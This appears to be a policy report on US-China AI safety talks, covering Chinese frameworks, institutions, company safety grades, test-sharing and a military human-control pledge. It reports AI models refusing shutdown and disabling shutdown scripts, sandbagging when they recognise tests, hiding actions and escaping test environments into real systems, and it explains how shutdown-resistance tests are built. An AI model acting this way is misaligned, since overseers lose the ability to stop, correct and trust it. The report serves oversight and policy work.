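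Both versions treated loss of control as a future risk. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released on 14 September, has a box on behaviour that had already happened. Citing industry reports, the committee says some models refused a user's order to shut down and altered or disabled the shutdown script, while others recognised a test and deliberately did worse or hid what they had done. It also says some broke out of their test environment to improve their scores and got into real outside systems. The committee names no company, but the last case closely resembles the intrusion by OpenAI's agents into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. In the preface, the committee also asks whether AI that improves itself could develop beyond what humans can foresee and control.

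An American safety researcher would recognise all of this. The box is close to this report's definition of loss of control, because operators cannot promptly stop a model that disables its own shutdown script. The two governments could translate this passage as a first entry for a common list of risks.

The rest of the framework is less familiar. The committee makes promoting AI innovation and development the "first priority", though the same sentence gives development and safety equal weight. It lists export controls as a safety risk because "individual countries" could use them to cut off chips and software. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a Korean commentary, identifies several more risks that American lists lack, including illegal content that threatens ideological security, "cognitive warfare" and damage to cultural diversity. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and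 the committee uses it for all of these risks, so when a Chinese official agrees that "AI safety" is important, an American should ask which risks the official means.

China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) is sceptical, arguing that key parts of the Chinese state's idea of safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". This is a good reason for American negotiators to keep censorship out of any joint text, but a weaker reason to doubt that Chinese officials also worry about an AI agent breaking into a power company.

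The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, noted that Framework 2.0 was not binding but might preview standards and possibly rules. Some rules have since followed. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy on AI agents that lists "operational loss of control" among the security risks. It requires developers to get better at discovering, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Brian Tse, who runs Concordia, told reporters it would be the first of its kind in the world.

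Most of this work is about ordinary failures. TC260's 90-page report on agent safety deals mainly with data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and faults that spread from one system to another. It also includes limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* interprets as a sign of some concern about losing control. China has had AI emergency-response guidelines since September 2025, but they mention frontier risks only briefly, according to AI Safety in China. They would probably give officials little help during a loss-of-control incident.

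### Who handles AI in Beijing, and whether they agree

Chinese institutions reacted differently to the same news over three days in September, just after several American AI leaders had called for slower development of frontier AI and shortly before Xi was due to leave for Washington. On Sunday the 13th, state security minister Chen Yixin wrote that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. The state-run Global Times called Anthropic's proposal a "Cold War playbook". On Monday, TC260 released its new framework, which calmly describes models resisting shutdown. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun complained of "fearmongering" the same day, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. By Tuesday, Guo was calling on everyone to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from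 getting out of control", according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

These statements are consistent, but they come from offices with different jobs. The state security minister was worried about American models being used against China. The CAC is concerned about models in general. Wang Lihong, a senior official there, had said on 1 September that frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems called for particular vigilance. The foreign ministry wants the United Nations to play the main role in governing AI and objects to arrangements that leave China out. An American who heard only one of the three would get a distorted idea of what Beijing fears.

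None of these offices leads the talks. A commerce ministry spokesman confirmed in September that they are part of the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The science ministry, the planning agency, the CAC and the industry ministry took part in the earlier official talks as supporting agencies. *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, from Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, argues that Beijing treated those talks largely as a way to steady the wider relationship, much like past climate dialogues. Making the new talks part of trade consultations fits that approach. As a result, the Chinese officials taking part may know more about trade than about AI safety testing, and the American side has the same problem.

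Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders' endorsement "produces a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, set thresholds and follow up. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University made a similar point in China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), saying the two governments should identify the responsible departments and decide which incidents require notification. He expected that several departments would have to coordinate.

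Beijing has not publicly named anyone to answer technical questions from Washington. The best candidate is the group within TC260 that writes AI safety standards. According to AI Safety in China, the group's chair comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a leading state-backed research institute. Its vice-chairs come from CNCERT, the national cybersecurity emergency response team; the state think tank CAICT; and police and security-testing bodies. If an American tester asked whether the Chinese count a model as refusing shutdown when it obeys the order but restarts itself a minute later, the group's members could discuss the question competently, but they would probably need the CAC's permission to reply.

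The China AI Safety and Development Association began work in February 2025 and describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries, according to a separate Carnegie Endowment (2025) article. It is well suited to discussions of research, but questions about what a Chinese rule requires belong with TC260, and questions about an attack in progress belong with CNCERT. If Washington sent all three kinds of question to the trade negotiators, it could wait a long time for answers.

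### What Chinese scientists work on

Concordia's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) found that Chinese researchers had published nearly 15 technical papers a month on frontier AI safety over the previous six months, and identified 11 groups that had written a substantial portion of them. Some of the papers were about misuse of AI in biology and chemistry, and others tested language models for power-seeking. The count is a useful baseline, but it is more than two years old. It also measures how much some researchers publish, so it doesn't show how many of China's AI scientists share the concern.

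Senior experts in the two countries describe similar risks. Tse said that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ in how they frame and prioritise them. Sun's list of shared risks consists of AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control over agents, which nearly matches the definition of frontier risks used here. At the Shanghai conference in July 2025, the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned about AI's misuse for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the event. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia have jointly produced a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework.

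All these people chose to speak publicly, often to foreigners, so they are not a random sample of Chinese scientists. It is also unclear how much officials listen to them. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* found that academics were debating AI governance intensely but seemed to have limited influence on policy. China Media Project adds that the Party's goals for AI as a source of national strength seriously constrain individual scientists and companies. The researchers' concerns still appear in Framework 3.0, but nobody outside the drafting group can say whether the drafters included them because of the researchers or because of this summer's accidents.

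### How Chinese companies score

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the most systematic comparison of companies. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside reviewers graded nine developers on 37 indicators in six categories. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers relied mostly on public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures, plus a questionnaire that five of the nine companies completed. An A is worth 4.0 points and an F is worth 0. The earlier scores below come from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December.

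| Company | Country | Score, December 2025 | Score and grade, July 2026 | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.67 | 2.66 (C+) | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | 2.31 | 2.28 (C) | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US | 2.08 | 2.01 (C) | C | D |
| Meta | US | 1.10 | 1.32 (D+) | D- | F |
| Z.ai | China | 1.12 | 0.88 (D-) | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.98 | 0.87 (D-) | C- | F |
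| xAI | US | 1.17 | 0.65 (F) | F | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 1.02 | 0.47 (F) | D- | F |
| Mistral | France | not graded | 0.33 (F) | F | F |

The three Chinese companies average 0.74 and the five American ones 1.78. The gap between Anthropic and xAI is nearly twice as large. All three Chinese companies scored lower in the second edition than in the first. Z.ai told the institute last winter that it was developing a plan for existential risk, but it still got an F in that category in July.

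In the column for current harms, Z.ai and Alibaba get a C-, better than Meta and much better than xAI. Chinese companies can evidently do some kinds of safety work, but they do least on dangers that have not yet materialised.

Because the index relies heavily on what companies publish, one that tests carefully and says nothing will score badly. CAICT, for example, runs its own safety evaluations, for which companies register and receive certificates (ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*). Some of that work may never reach a foreign reviewer. Tests of the models themselves avoid this problem, and they are not much kinder:

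- A risk evaluation found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 does not refuse requests for help with biological weapons as reliably as American models do, as MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, reported in May.
- In August, Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 got around a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.
- *Red Lines*, an American think tank's assessment of seven Chinese developers, puts DeepSeek-based agents at 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. A ratio like this can sound worse than it is, because it doesn't tell us how often either group complied.
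- A major state-affiliated Chinese think tank tested coding models in late 2025 and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks, as AI Safety in China reported.

The Chinese think tank's result is the most useful of these to a negotiator, because Chinese officials can't easily dismiss it as American propaganda and can discuss it without conceding anything to Washington.

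Practice may also have improved since the July grades. In September and October, Concordia's briefings covered a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance and steps by Kimi's developer to curb cyberattacks. Thorbecke (2026) argued in a 1 December column, *The AI arms race has a new front*, that China's AI industry was finding it harder to treat safety as a side issue. The July grades are therefore not a reliable description of practice in December, and the institute's next edition should show whether these steps are isolated.

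### The military and the public

Most of the available statements on military AI come from people who don't command forces. In September, Sun Lei, a Chinese diplomat at the United Nations, urged governments to be cautious with military AI to avoid strategic miscalculation and an arms race. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel now at Tsinghua, favours a crisis mechanism for AI with clear conditions for making contact. According to AI Safety in China, China's official white paper on arms control flagged the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals but did not address AI-driven cyberattacks or AI's role in other weapons of mass destruction. Serving officers may hold different views, and Chinese doctrine on military AI is a separate question.

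At least some Chinese internet users will pay attention to a warning about an AI product on their own computer. In March, many were installing OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, a hobby they called "lobster farming". CNCERT warned that hidden instructions on web pages could trick the agent into leaking data. A week later the Ministry of State Security issued a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", and the topic passed a million views on the social network RedNote, according to AI Safety in China. That figure may include repeat views, and it doesn't show whether people worry about biological weapons or loss of control. Finding that out would require a survey with a representative sample and published questions, ideally the same questions that a pollster has put to Americans.

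### Three explanations for weak company practice

Chinese developers do little about risks that their own regulator describes plainly. They may not know about the risks, they may know but put other aims first, or they may suspect that American safety talk is meant to slow China down. It matters which explanation is right because each problem has a different remedy. A good technical briefing helps developers who don't know about the risks, but it won't persuade a company that has decided to ship first, and it may irritate one that already suspects a trick.

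For the leading companies, ignorance is the least convincing explanation. Companies helped draft Framework 3.0, which had 26 contributing organisations by OhmyNews' count, and Z.ai has discussed existential risk with a foreign grader. Smaller firms that build agents on someone else's model may well not know how such agents fail.

There is better evidence that companies and officials rank frontier risks below other aims. In late 2025 the think tank that tested the coding models published a general report on AI safety, which accepted that loss of control of very advanced AI was a real risk but made it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. The "first priority" in Framework 3.0 also suggests this ranking, as do Chinese companies' higher grades on current harms than on existential safety. The ranking predates this summer's accidents, so it may already be changing.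 Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium argues that only a major security incident could change Beijing's mind about releasing model weights openly. Judging by its conduct over COVID-19, she also expects that Beijing would close itself off rather than share what had happened (Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*).

Chinese suspicion of American motives is also real. China Daily called the American leaders' proposal a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance, and TC260 listed export controls among the dangers. A former US official interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* recalled that Beijing gave early American approaches a "cold shoulder" and was angry about export controls. But suspicion explains China's diplomacy better than its engineering, since a company can distrust Anthropic's motives completely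 and still not want its own agent to attack its customers. Schaefer reads Beijing as taking the risk seriously and disputing only the premise that China's progress is the problem. That would explain both the rejection of a slowdown and the drafting of a mandatory agent standard.

On current evidence, priorities probably explain most of the weak practice, and suspicion probably explains much of the cool reaction to American proposals, though better evidence could be gathered.

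| Explanation | What we should see if it is right | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Companies don't know of the risk | Practice improves soon after a technical briefing, without a new rule or incentive | Ask developers how they would detect a model that had disabled its own shutdown script |
| Companies rank it below other aims | Engineers can describe the risk, but safety work gets few staff and little computing power | Ask which test result would have delayed the last release, and who could have ordered the delay |
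| Companies suspect American motives | Developers accept a test from TC260 or the UN and refuse the same test from an American body | Offer one test through both routes, and have American companies take it first |

The mandatory standard will provide a natural experiment when it takes effect. If most companies comply within weeks, they already knew what to do and had not bothered. If they try hard and still fail, they lack skill or resources, which none of the three explanations covers. That failure would be the strongest argument for sharing test methods with them.

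A company's silence is harder to interpret. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's questionnaire, but suspicion of Americans may not be the reason, since the American company xAI and the French company Mistral didn't answer it either, and Z.ai, which is Chinese, did.

### Applying the same standard to the United States

American views are uneven in much the same way. No American company scored better than a D+ on existential safety, and Meta and xAI got the same F as the three Chinese developers. The F doesn't prove that DeepSeek's founders are unaware of the danger, because xAI's owner, Elon Musk, clearly knows about it. In September, two months after xAI got its F, China Daily counted him among the American leaders calling for restraint.

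The two governments also voice similar suspicions of each other. While the Global Times was accusing Americans of using safety to hold China back, Trump was warning that regulation would let China overtake the United States. David Sacks, one of his AI advisers, said on Fox News of a possible agreement with Beijing that "we don't have trust and we can't verify" (quoted in Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026). According to ChinaTalk's former official, members of Trump's team had at first dismissed AI safety altogether.

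The best American companies publish far more about their safety work than any Chinese company does, so outsiders can criticise them in detail. But China's central government has published a more explicit account of loss of control than you would expect from its companies' grades, and it is turning parts of that account into rules. An American delegation would do better to ask which test result would have delayed the last Chinese release, and to bring the American companies' answers to the same question, rather than waste its first meeting explaining the risks to the Chinese.

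## Choosing the agenda and deciding what can be shared

An American delegation can ask which test result would have delayed the release of a Chinese AI system only if testing is on the agenda. The two governments came to their first official talks devoted to AI, in Geneva in May 2024, with different ideas of what the meeting was for, and the conversation soon moved to a subject the Americans had not come to discuss.

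### What went wrong in Geneva

The two governments described the agenda differently before they met. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), the meeting would be about AI "risk and safety". The Chinese foreign ministry, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), listed technological risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern". The last item was broad enough to include almost any topic, including American technology restrictions.

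Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side, which included officials from the Commerce Department. Yang Tao, who ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side, which included officials from the science and industry ministries, the planning agency, the internet regulator and the Party's foreign affairs office.

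Four people who attended the meeting told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the paper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap".

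Both governments called the talks constructive, but their readouts have little else in common. The White House said the Americans had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", which the Chinese readout omitted. Only the Chinese readout, translated by Geopolitechs (2024), mentions that China called for the United Nations to lead on AI governance and took a "stern stance" on American restrictions. Neither side gave a date for another meeting.

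Analysts disagree about why there wasn't one. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) blames a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political officials. It also says the meeting focused on military applications, which neither readout mentions. Asia Society argues that generalists staffed the channel on both sides. The lists of agencies fit this account better, because Chhabra and Center were policy officials and Yang's team included the agencies that regulate AI in China.

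The change of president probably mattered more than either problem. Judging by the title of an earlier Geopolitechs article, the two governments agreed at some point to hold a second round, so the quarrel over export controls hadn't ended the process. Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue and found them uninterested. RSIS (2024), a Singapore research school, had warned within a week of the Geneva meeting that a Trump administration might suspend the talks. Still, Geneva had produced no project, working group or next date, so the new team had very little to cancel.

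Biden and Xi did better in Lima six months later with a much narrower subject. *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026) describes their single sentence on nuclear weapons as the presidents' first substantive joint statement on AI's dangers to national security. One success doesn't prove that narrow subjects always work, but a delegation could reasonably choose one question that both sides can answer over a broad exchange of views.

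### What each government wants to discuss now

The September texts provide only for talks on "risks and benefits", so the agendas have to be inferred from officials' other statements. Before the New York talks, Bessent said he was open to discussing "shared risks" (Curi and Caputo, 2026, in *Scoop*). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Nikkei report that the Americans planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of AI agents, and to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that chip export controls were excluded. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

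| Subject | American position | Chinese position | Who names it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents out of control | Reported plan to raise *misuse* of agents, September 2026 | Foreign ministry, September 2026: strengthen safeguards so that AI does not get out of control | China; the US only in part |
| Attacks by non-state actors | Bessent, May 2026: keep advanced models away from them | Xi, September 2026: jointly prevent misuse and abuse | Both, though Xi did not specify the attackers |
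| Testing before release | Bessent, November 2026: exchange best practices | No official reply to his proposal; Chinese scholars favour exchanges | US |
| Human control | Bessent, November 2026: keep human judgment "firmly in command" | Xi, November 2026: keep AI under human control | Both |
| Access to technology | Greer, September 2026: chip controls excluded | Geneva, 2024: objected to American restrictions | Kept out |
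| Development aid | Geneva, 2024: AI should benefit developing countries too; September 2026 text: only "benefits" | Foreign ministry, May 2026: AI should serve the "common welfare of the international community" | China, in general terms |
| Role of the United Nations | Kratsios, September 2026: no global governance | Geneva, 2024: the UN should lead | China; the US refuses |

The two sides have partly switched positions on loss of control. Chinese officials considered the subject academic in 2024, but their president and a foreign ministry spokesman now talk about it openly. Trump's officials talk more about attackers and competitors. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times in May, before this summer's accidents, that Beijing's level of urgency had risen. An American delegation could take advantage of this change by asking the Chinese what they mean by "out of control". The two sides may also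 agree less about human control than the table suggests. Bessent has mostly applied the phrase "human control" to military decisions, while China's standards committee worries about a model that disables its own shutdown script.

The American refusal to discuss global governance needn't block the talks. Asia Society expects Beijing to steer AI governance towards the UN and the World AI Cooperation Organization it wants to host in Shanghai. A Chinese delegate can spend ten minutes making that case and record it in the Chinese readout without the Americans accepting it. Development could have its own session, because both governments promised to discuss benefits. It would help if the Chinese then proposed something specific, such as safety training for officials in poorer countries, since "common welfare" is too vague to act on.

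MacCarthy and Schonander would exclude export controls, Chinese access to American models, and American pressure on China to stop releasing open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. They would still discuss how to make open models safer. Chinese access will be hard to keep off the agenda. Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request to use its Mythos model, and some Chinese researchers argue that nobody can assess a system's safety without access to it. Asia Society notes that officials in Washington easily interpret this argument as a demand for American technology.

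Analysts also disagree about how much to expect from the remaining subjects. MacCarthy and Schonander want each side to describe its own practices, without bargaining or even trying to agree on shared norms. The analyst Chris McGuire, whom they quote, wants agreements that put some limits on development in both countries. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, told a Brookings audience in October that arms control was the wrong framework at this stage and that he preferred standards and guidelines (China Daily). The lack of trust is a reason to start by exchanging information. But MacCarthy and Schonander wrote in July, before the two governments agreed on an incident channel, and such a channel is of little use unless both sides share some norm about when to call.

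### "Super intelligence" and "artificial intelligence"

The US government says the two leaders agreed to a new name for AI, "super intelligence". Trump wrote after meeting Xi that Xi "seemed to like" the term, according to Mint. The Chinese foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this, and politely avoided adopting the term. An unnamed spokesperson's statement respected the American wording and added that all parties could "seek consensus" as the technology develops.

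For now, the difference in terms doesn't change which systems the dialogue covers. Trump introduced his term because he disliked the word "artificial", and his officials use it for the whole technology, including chatbots. It could cause a problem if someone later read it literally. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people, as Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, did in a November essay that VOA quoted. On that reading, no accident so far has been an "SI incident", which would give a government an excuse not to disclose one. One sentence in the next joint text, saying that both terms cover the same systems, would remove that excuse.

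It will be harder to agree on which AI systems deserve special attention. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, expected the two sides to try in September to agree on basic terms "like what defines a frontier AI model" (Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*). Under Trump's executive order of June 2026, American officials use a classified test of cyber capabilities to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". They can't show the Chinese that definition without revealing what they consider dangerous. The delegations could instead keep a list of named models and update it at each meeting, without either side explaining its threshold.

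### What a safety test consists of

Bessent's proposed exchange of testing practices is the most concrete item on the American agenda. The Carnegie Endowment recommended the same starting point in May, comparing AI testing to crash-testing cars. Its analysts noted that the comparison is imperfect because AI tests are immature and mostly unstandardised, and because a model can change after release as developers update it and users discover new abilities.

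An evaluation begins with a specific worry, for example that an agent will stop its operator from shutting it down. The testers build a situation where this could happen. They might give the agent a long programming task on an isolated computer (a sandbox) and tell it halfway through that a script will soon shut it down. They choose the agent's tools and instructions, and whether its safety filters are on. They run the test many times, read the records and count the runs in which the agent interfered with the script. Somebody also has to decide how high that rate must be for the release to be held back.

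Each of these choices affects the result. Suppose an agent interferes in 1 percent of runs. A team that runs the test 20 times has about an 82 percent chance (0.99^20) of seeing no interference, while a team that runs it 300 times has about a 5 percent chance. Two honest teams could therefore report opposite results for the same agent.

Testers may also use a "red team", people or programs that deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Carnegie's analysts suggest that the two countries discuss how to organise such teams. At the Brookings event in October, Matt Sheehan, who works on China and AI at Carnegie, also proposed discussing how to evaluate the risk of losing control of AI and how to test a model that behaves differently when it detects a test. Engineers in both countries need answers to these questions, and a terrorist couldn't learn how to make a weapon from them.

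### Which parts of a test are safe to share

The same can't be said of every test. To find out whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, specialists write questions about the difficult steps and record what a correct answer looks like. Those questions and answers would help the people the test is meant to stop. "Sharing testing methods" is too broad for a negotiator to approve or refuse as a whole, so it helps to consider its parts separately. The entries below are judgements that specialists would want to refine.

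| What is shared | Could it help a rival build better AI? | Could it help a rival attack? | Reasonable starting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test design: the worry, the set-up, the scoring rules | A little, if it includes tricks for getting a model's best performance | Little for loss of control; more for cyber and biology, where it shows which weaknesses worry officials | Share for loss of control; review the rest case by case |
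| Test questions and answers | Yes. Hard tasks make good training material, and a model trained on them will pass without being safer | Yes, for cyber and weapons questions | Share a few retired or harmless examples |
| Results | Somewhat, because they show how far ahead a developer is | Yes, while a reported weakness remains open | Share a general finding first and details after the repair |
| Mitigations: filters, training methods, sandboxes | Yes, in part, since a model that follows instructions better is also a better product | Yes, if they show exactly what a filter misses | Share principles and published methods; withhold settings |

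*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall et al., 2025) addresses the same question for safety research in general. It considers whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm, and concludes that two areas may be suitable: shared protocols, and research on verification, meaning ways to check a claim about an AI system. A protocol for testing shutdown would specify the number of runs, the tools allowed and what counts as interference. It carries little risk on any of the paper's three criteria, and it would give both sides a common term they could use.

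Their conclusion doesn't settle which dangers to discuss first. Asia Society suggests that weapons risks may be the most tractable, since neither government wants third parties to acquire the knowledge. American nuclear laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting since April 2024. They also developed a filter with the company, and other American developers are receiving the method behind it, which gives some idea of what can be shared. Sharing that method with Beijing would be a much bigger step. Despite the shared interest, weapons tests are among the most dangerous to exchange. Cyber tests would be an even worse place to start, because each government suspects the other of preparing attacks. Loss of control seems a better first subject, if the exchange leaves out weapons and hacking tasks.

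American critics can object that any help with safety makes Chinese products more reliable and so more competitive. They are partly right, as the last row of the table shows. The case for helping anyway depends on how capable Chinese models are and who uses them. Bessent called the Chinese "substantially behind" in May. By October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models only about 3 percent behind their American rivals on benchmark scores, though such averages can hide large gaps on difficult tasks. Most of these models are open, so Americans can run them too, and an agent that ignores its operator in China may do the same in the United States. Chinese critics see American laboratories working closely with security agencies, and may suspect that an exchange of tests is a way to collect intelligence.

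### A first exchange that gives nothing away

Both suspicions would be easier to handle if the first exchange used a model that anyone can already download. An American team and a Chinese team could each write a test of whether the model resists shutdown, run it on their own computers, and then swap designs, totals and the records of a dozen runs. If the Americans reported resistance in 12 percent of runs and the Chinese in 3 percent, they would go through the records together and might find that the Chinese team hadn't counted runs in which the model shut down and then restarted itself. They would leave with a written definition of resistance to shutdown, and neither side would have handed over a model.

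This resembles what Kyle Chan of Brookings calls "selective sharing" of incidents, which would start with limited and partly public information. But an open model may be too weak to detect that it is being tested, so the exercise could miss the problem that Sheehan most wants to discuss. The exercise also wouldn't show whether either government would hold back a model that failed.

Choosing the two teams would take some work. The obvious American choice is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates frontier models. But CAISI can't stop a model's release, and in June officials reportedly told it to pause publishing its evaluations. The nearest Chinese equivalent, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network that doesn't test models itself, so Beijing would have to choose a member such as Shanghai AI Laboratory. Another member, the Beijing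 Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on the American Entity List, which would make its participation awkward.

Beijing has not publicly accepted Bessent's proposal, but senior Chinese officials have used similar language. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said in March 2024 that one should check the brakes before setting off, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

### What unofficial talks have agreed

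Scientists from the two countries have already agreed on more than their governments have. The best-known meetings are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together senior Chinese and Western researchers. In Beijing in March 2024, participants signed a statement of red lines for AI systems. They agreed that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, or unduly increase its own power. They also agreed that no system should substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or consistently mislead its designers about whether it could do any of these things. In Venice that September, participants called on governments to prepare jointly for AI emergencies, including through incident reporting.

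A red line is useful only if there is a good test for whether a system has crossed it. Engineers can test self-copying in a sandbox and agree on what counts, whereas officials could argue at length over what "unduly" means. These statements are therefore a good source of topics for exchanging tests. Chinese scholars have suggested other items. According to a summary in AI Safety in China, one scholar at Tsinghua University called a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and proposed exchanges on evaluation, joint or parallel scenario exercises and talks on terminology.

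Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, Brookings' partner in Track 2 talks, says such talks build expert consensus that can eventually support official talks. Some circumstantial evidence from the Chinese side supports this. Six months after the Beijing statement, China's standards committee included self-replication and power-seeking in its first safety framework, but researchers had discussed both ideas for years, so the committee may have found them elsewhere. Bessent's notification proposal resembles the Venice recommendation, but no public evidence connects the two.

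Two of the Chinese signatories, the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, have considerable influence in China's system, according to Asia Society. It also reports that American officials, including CAISI staff, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community, even at international conferences that both attended. Its analysts are watching whether Beijing includes Zeng Yi in its delegation. He runs an AI safety institute in Beijing and sits on a UN advisory body on AI, so he could discuss both the American proposal on testing and the Chinese one on global governance.

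## Working out what the pledge of human control over military decisions commits anyone to

Unlike scientists who sign statements on red lines, presidents can bind their armies, and the Trump administration says that Trump and Xi did something like this in Shenzhen on 19 November, when they agreed that humans must take part in military decisions involving AI. This is the only substantive principle on AI that anyone has attributed to both leaders, and the public evidence for the agreement is a few sentences Bessent said on television the next day.

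### What Biden and Xi agreed in Lima

Both governments published the Lima statement of November 2024, so their versions can be compared. According to the White House, Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese summary, in translation, put this in nearly the same terms. The American text added that the two countries should weigh the risks of military AI carefully and develop it prudently.

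The Lima sentence on nuclear weapons covers only the decision to use them, which very few people can make and which neither government had announced any plan to hand to a machine. It does not cover anything that happens before that decision. If an AI system misread radar data and produced a false warning of incoming missiles, a president who acted on the warning would still be making the decision, so the pledge would not be broken.

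Still, a Chinese or American official can cite both texts today and ask whether they still apply. Because Biden made the American half of the promise, either delegation could make the modest request that Trump and Xi reaffirm it in one sentence. On the same trip, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin agreed to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks, according to an NPR report carried by KJZZ, so the subject is open for discussion.

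### What each side says about Shenzhen

Bessent had a good view of the Shenzhen meeting. He sat beside Trump as it began, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. On CNBC he then described the agreement in three ways, all of which appear in a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
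- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

These are three different rules. The first covers every decision, however small. The second covers only major actions, but seems to apply for as long as they last. The third applies only at the moment of launch. A ship's gun that automatically fires at incoming missiles would break the first rule and probably comply with the other two. There is no treaty to consult, so this comparison relies on the exact wording of a television interview. That is a little unfair to Bessent, who may well have meant the same thing each time.

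The Chinese account is shorter and more general. Xi said the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which cited Xinhua. The sentence follows one about drugs, illegal immigration and online fraud, and it doesn't mention weapons or armed forces. Xi had already used the phrase in Shanghai in July, and it was in the headline of Stan's (2026) report on Xi's September talks with Trump, *‘Always under human control’*. Since Xi had been using the phrase for months, his repeating it in November can't show that he accepted a new limit on his military.

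The two governments published no joint text. NDTV noted after the meeting that the United States had not yet released an account of it, and a search for a later one found only the White House's September fact sheet, which is about the Washington visit.

The pledge is an American claim that the published Chinese account neither confirms nor contradicts. The most likely explanation is that Trump or Bessent raised the subject and Xi agreed in general terms, which would have been easy because he already says similar things in public. If so, Bessent's report was honest, and Chinese officers have received no new instructions.

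### The words that nobody has defined

The obvious problem is the word "major", which could refer to the number of troops, the expected deaths, the choice of target or the danger of escalation. TechRadar noted that the governments still have to decide which operations count and how much human participation is enough.

"Involved" is no clearer, but here American policy at least supplies some vocabulary. The Pentagon's rules on autonomy in weapons are in a document called Directive 3000.09. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by the research arm of Congress, explains its three levels of human involvement:

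| Level | What the human does |
|---|---|
| In the loop | Selects the targets, and the weapon attacks only those |
| On the loop | Watches the weapon select and attack targets, and can stop it |
| Out of the loop | Activates the weapon, which then selects and attacks targets without further intervention |

A person is "involved" at all three levels, if switching the weapon on counts.

Navies let some defensive guns fire automatically because a missile can arrive before a sailor has time to decide. A rule requiring a human decision for each shot would leave those ships open to attack, so both militaries would presumably want an exception for defensive systems. The exception would have to be carefully worded, since almost any weapon can be described as defensive.

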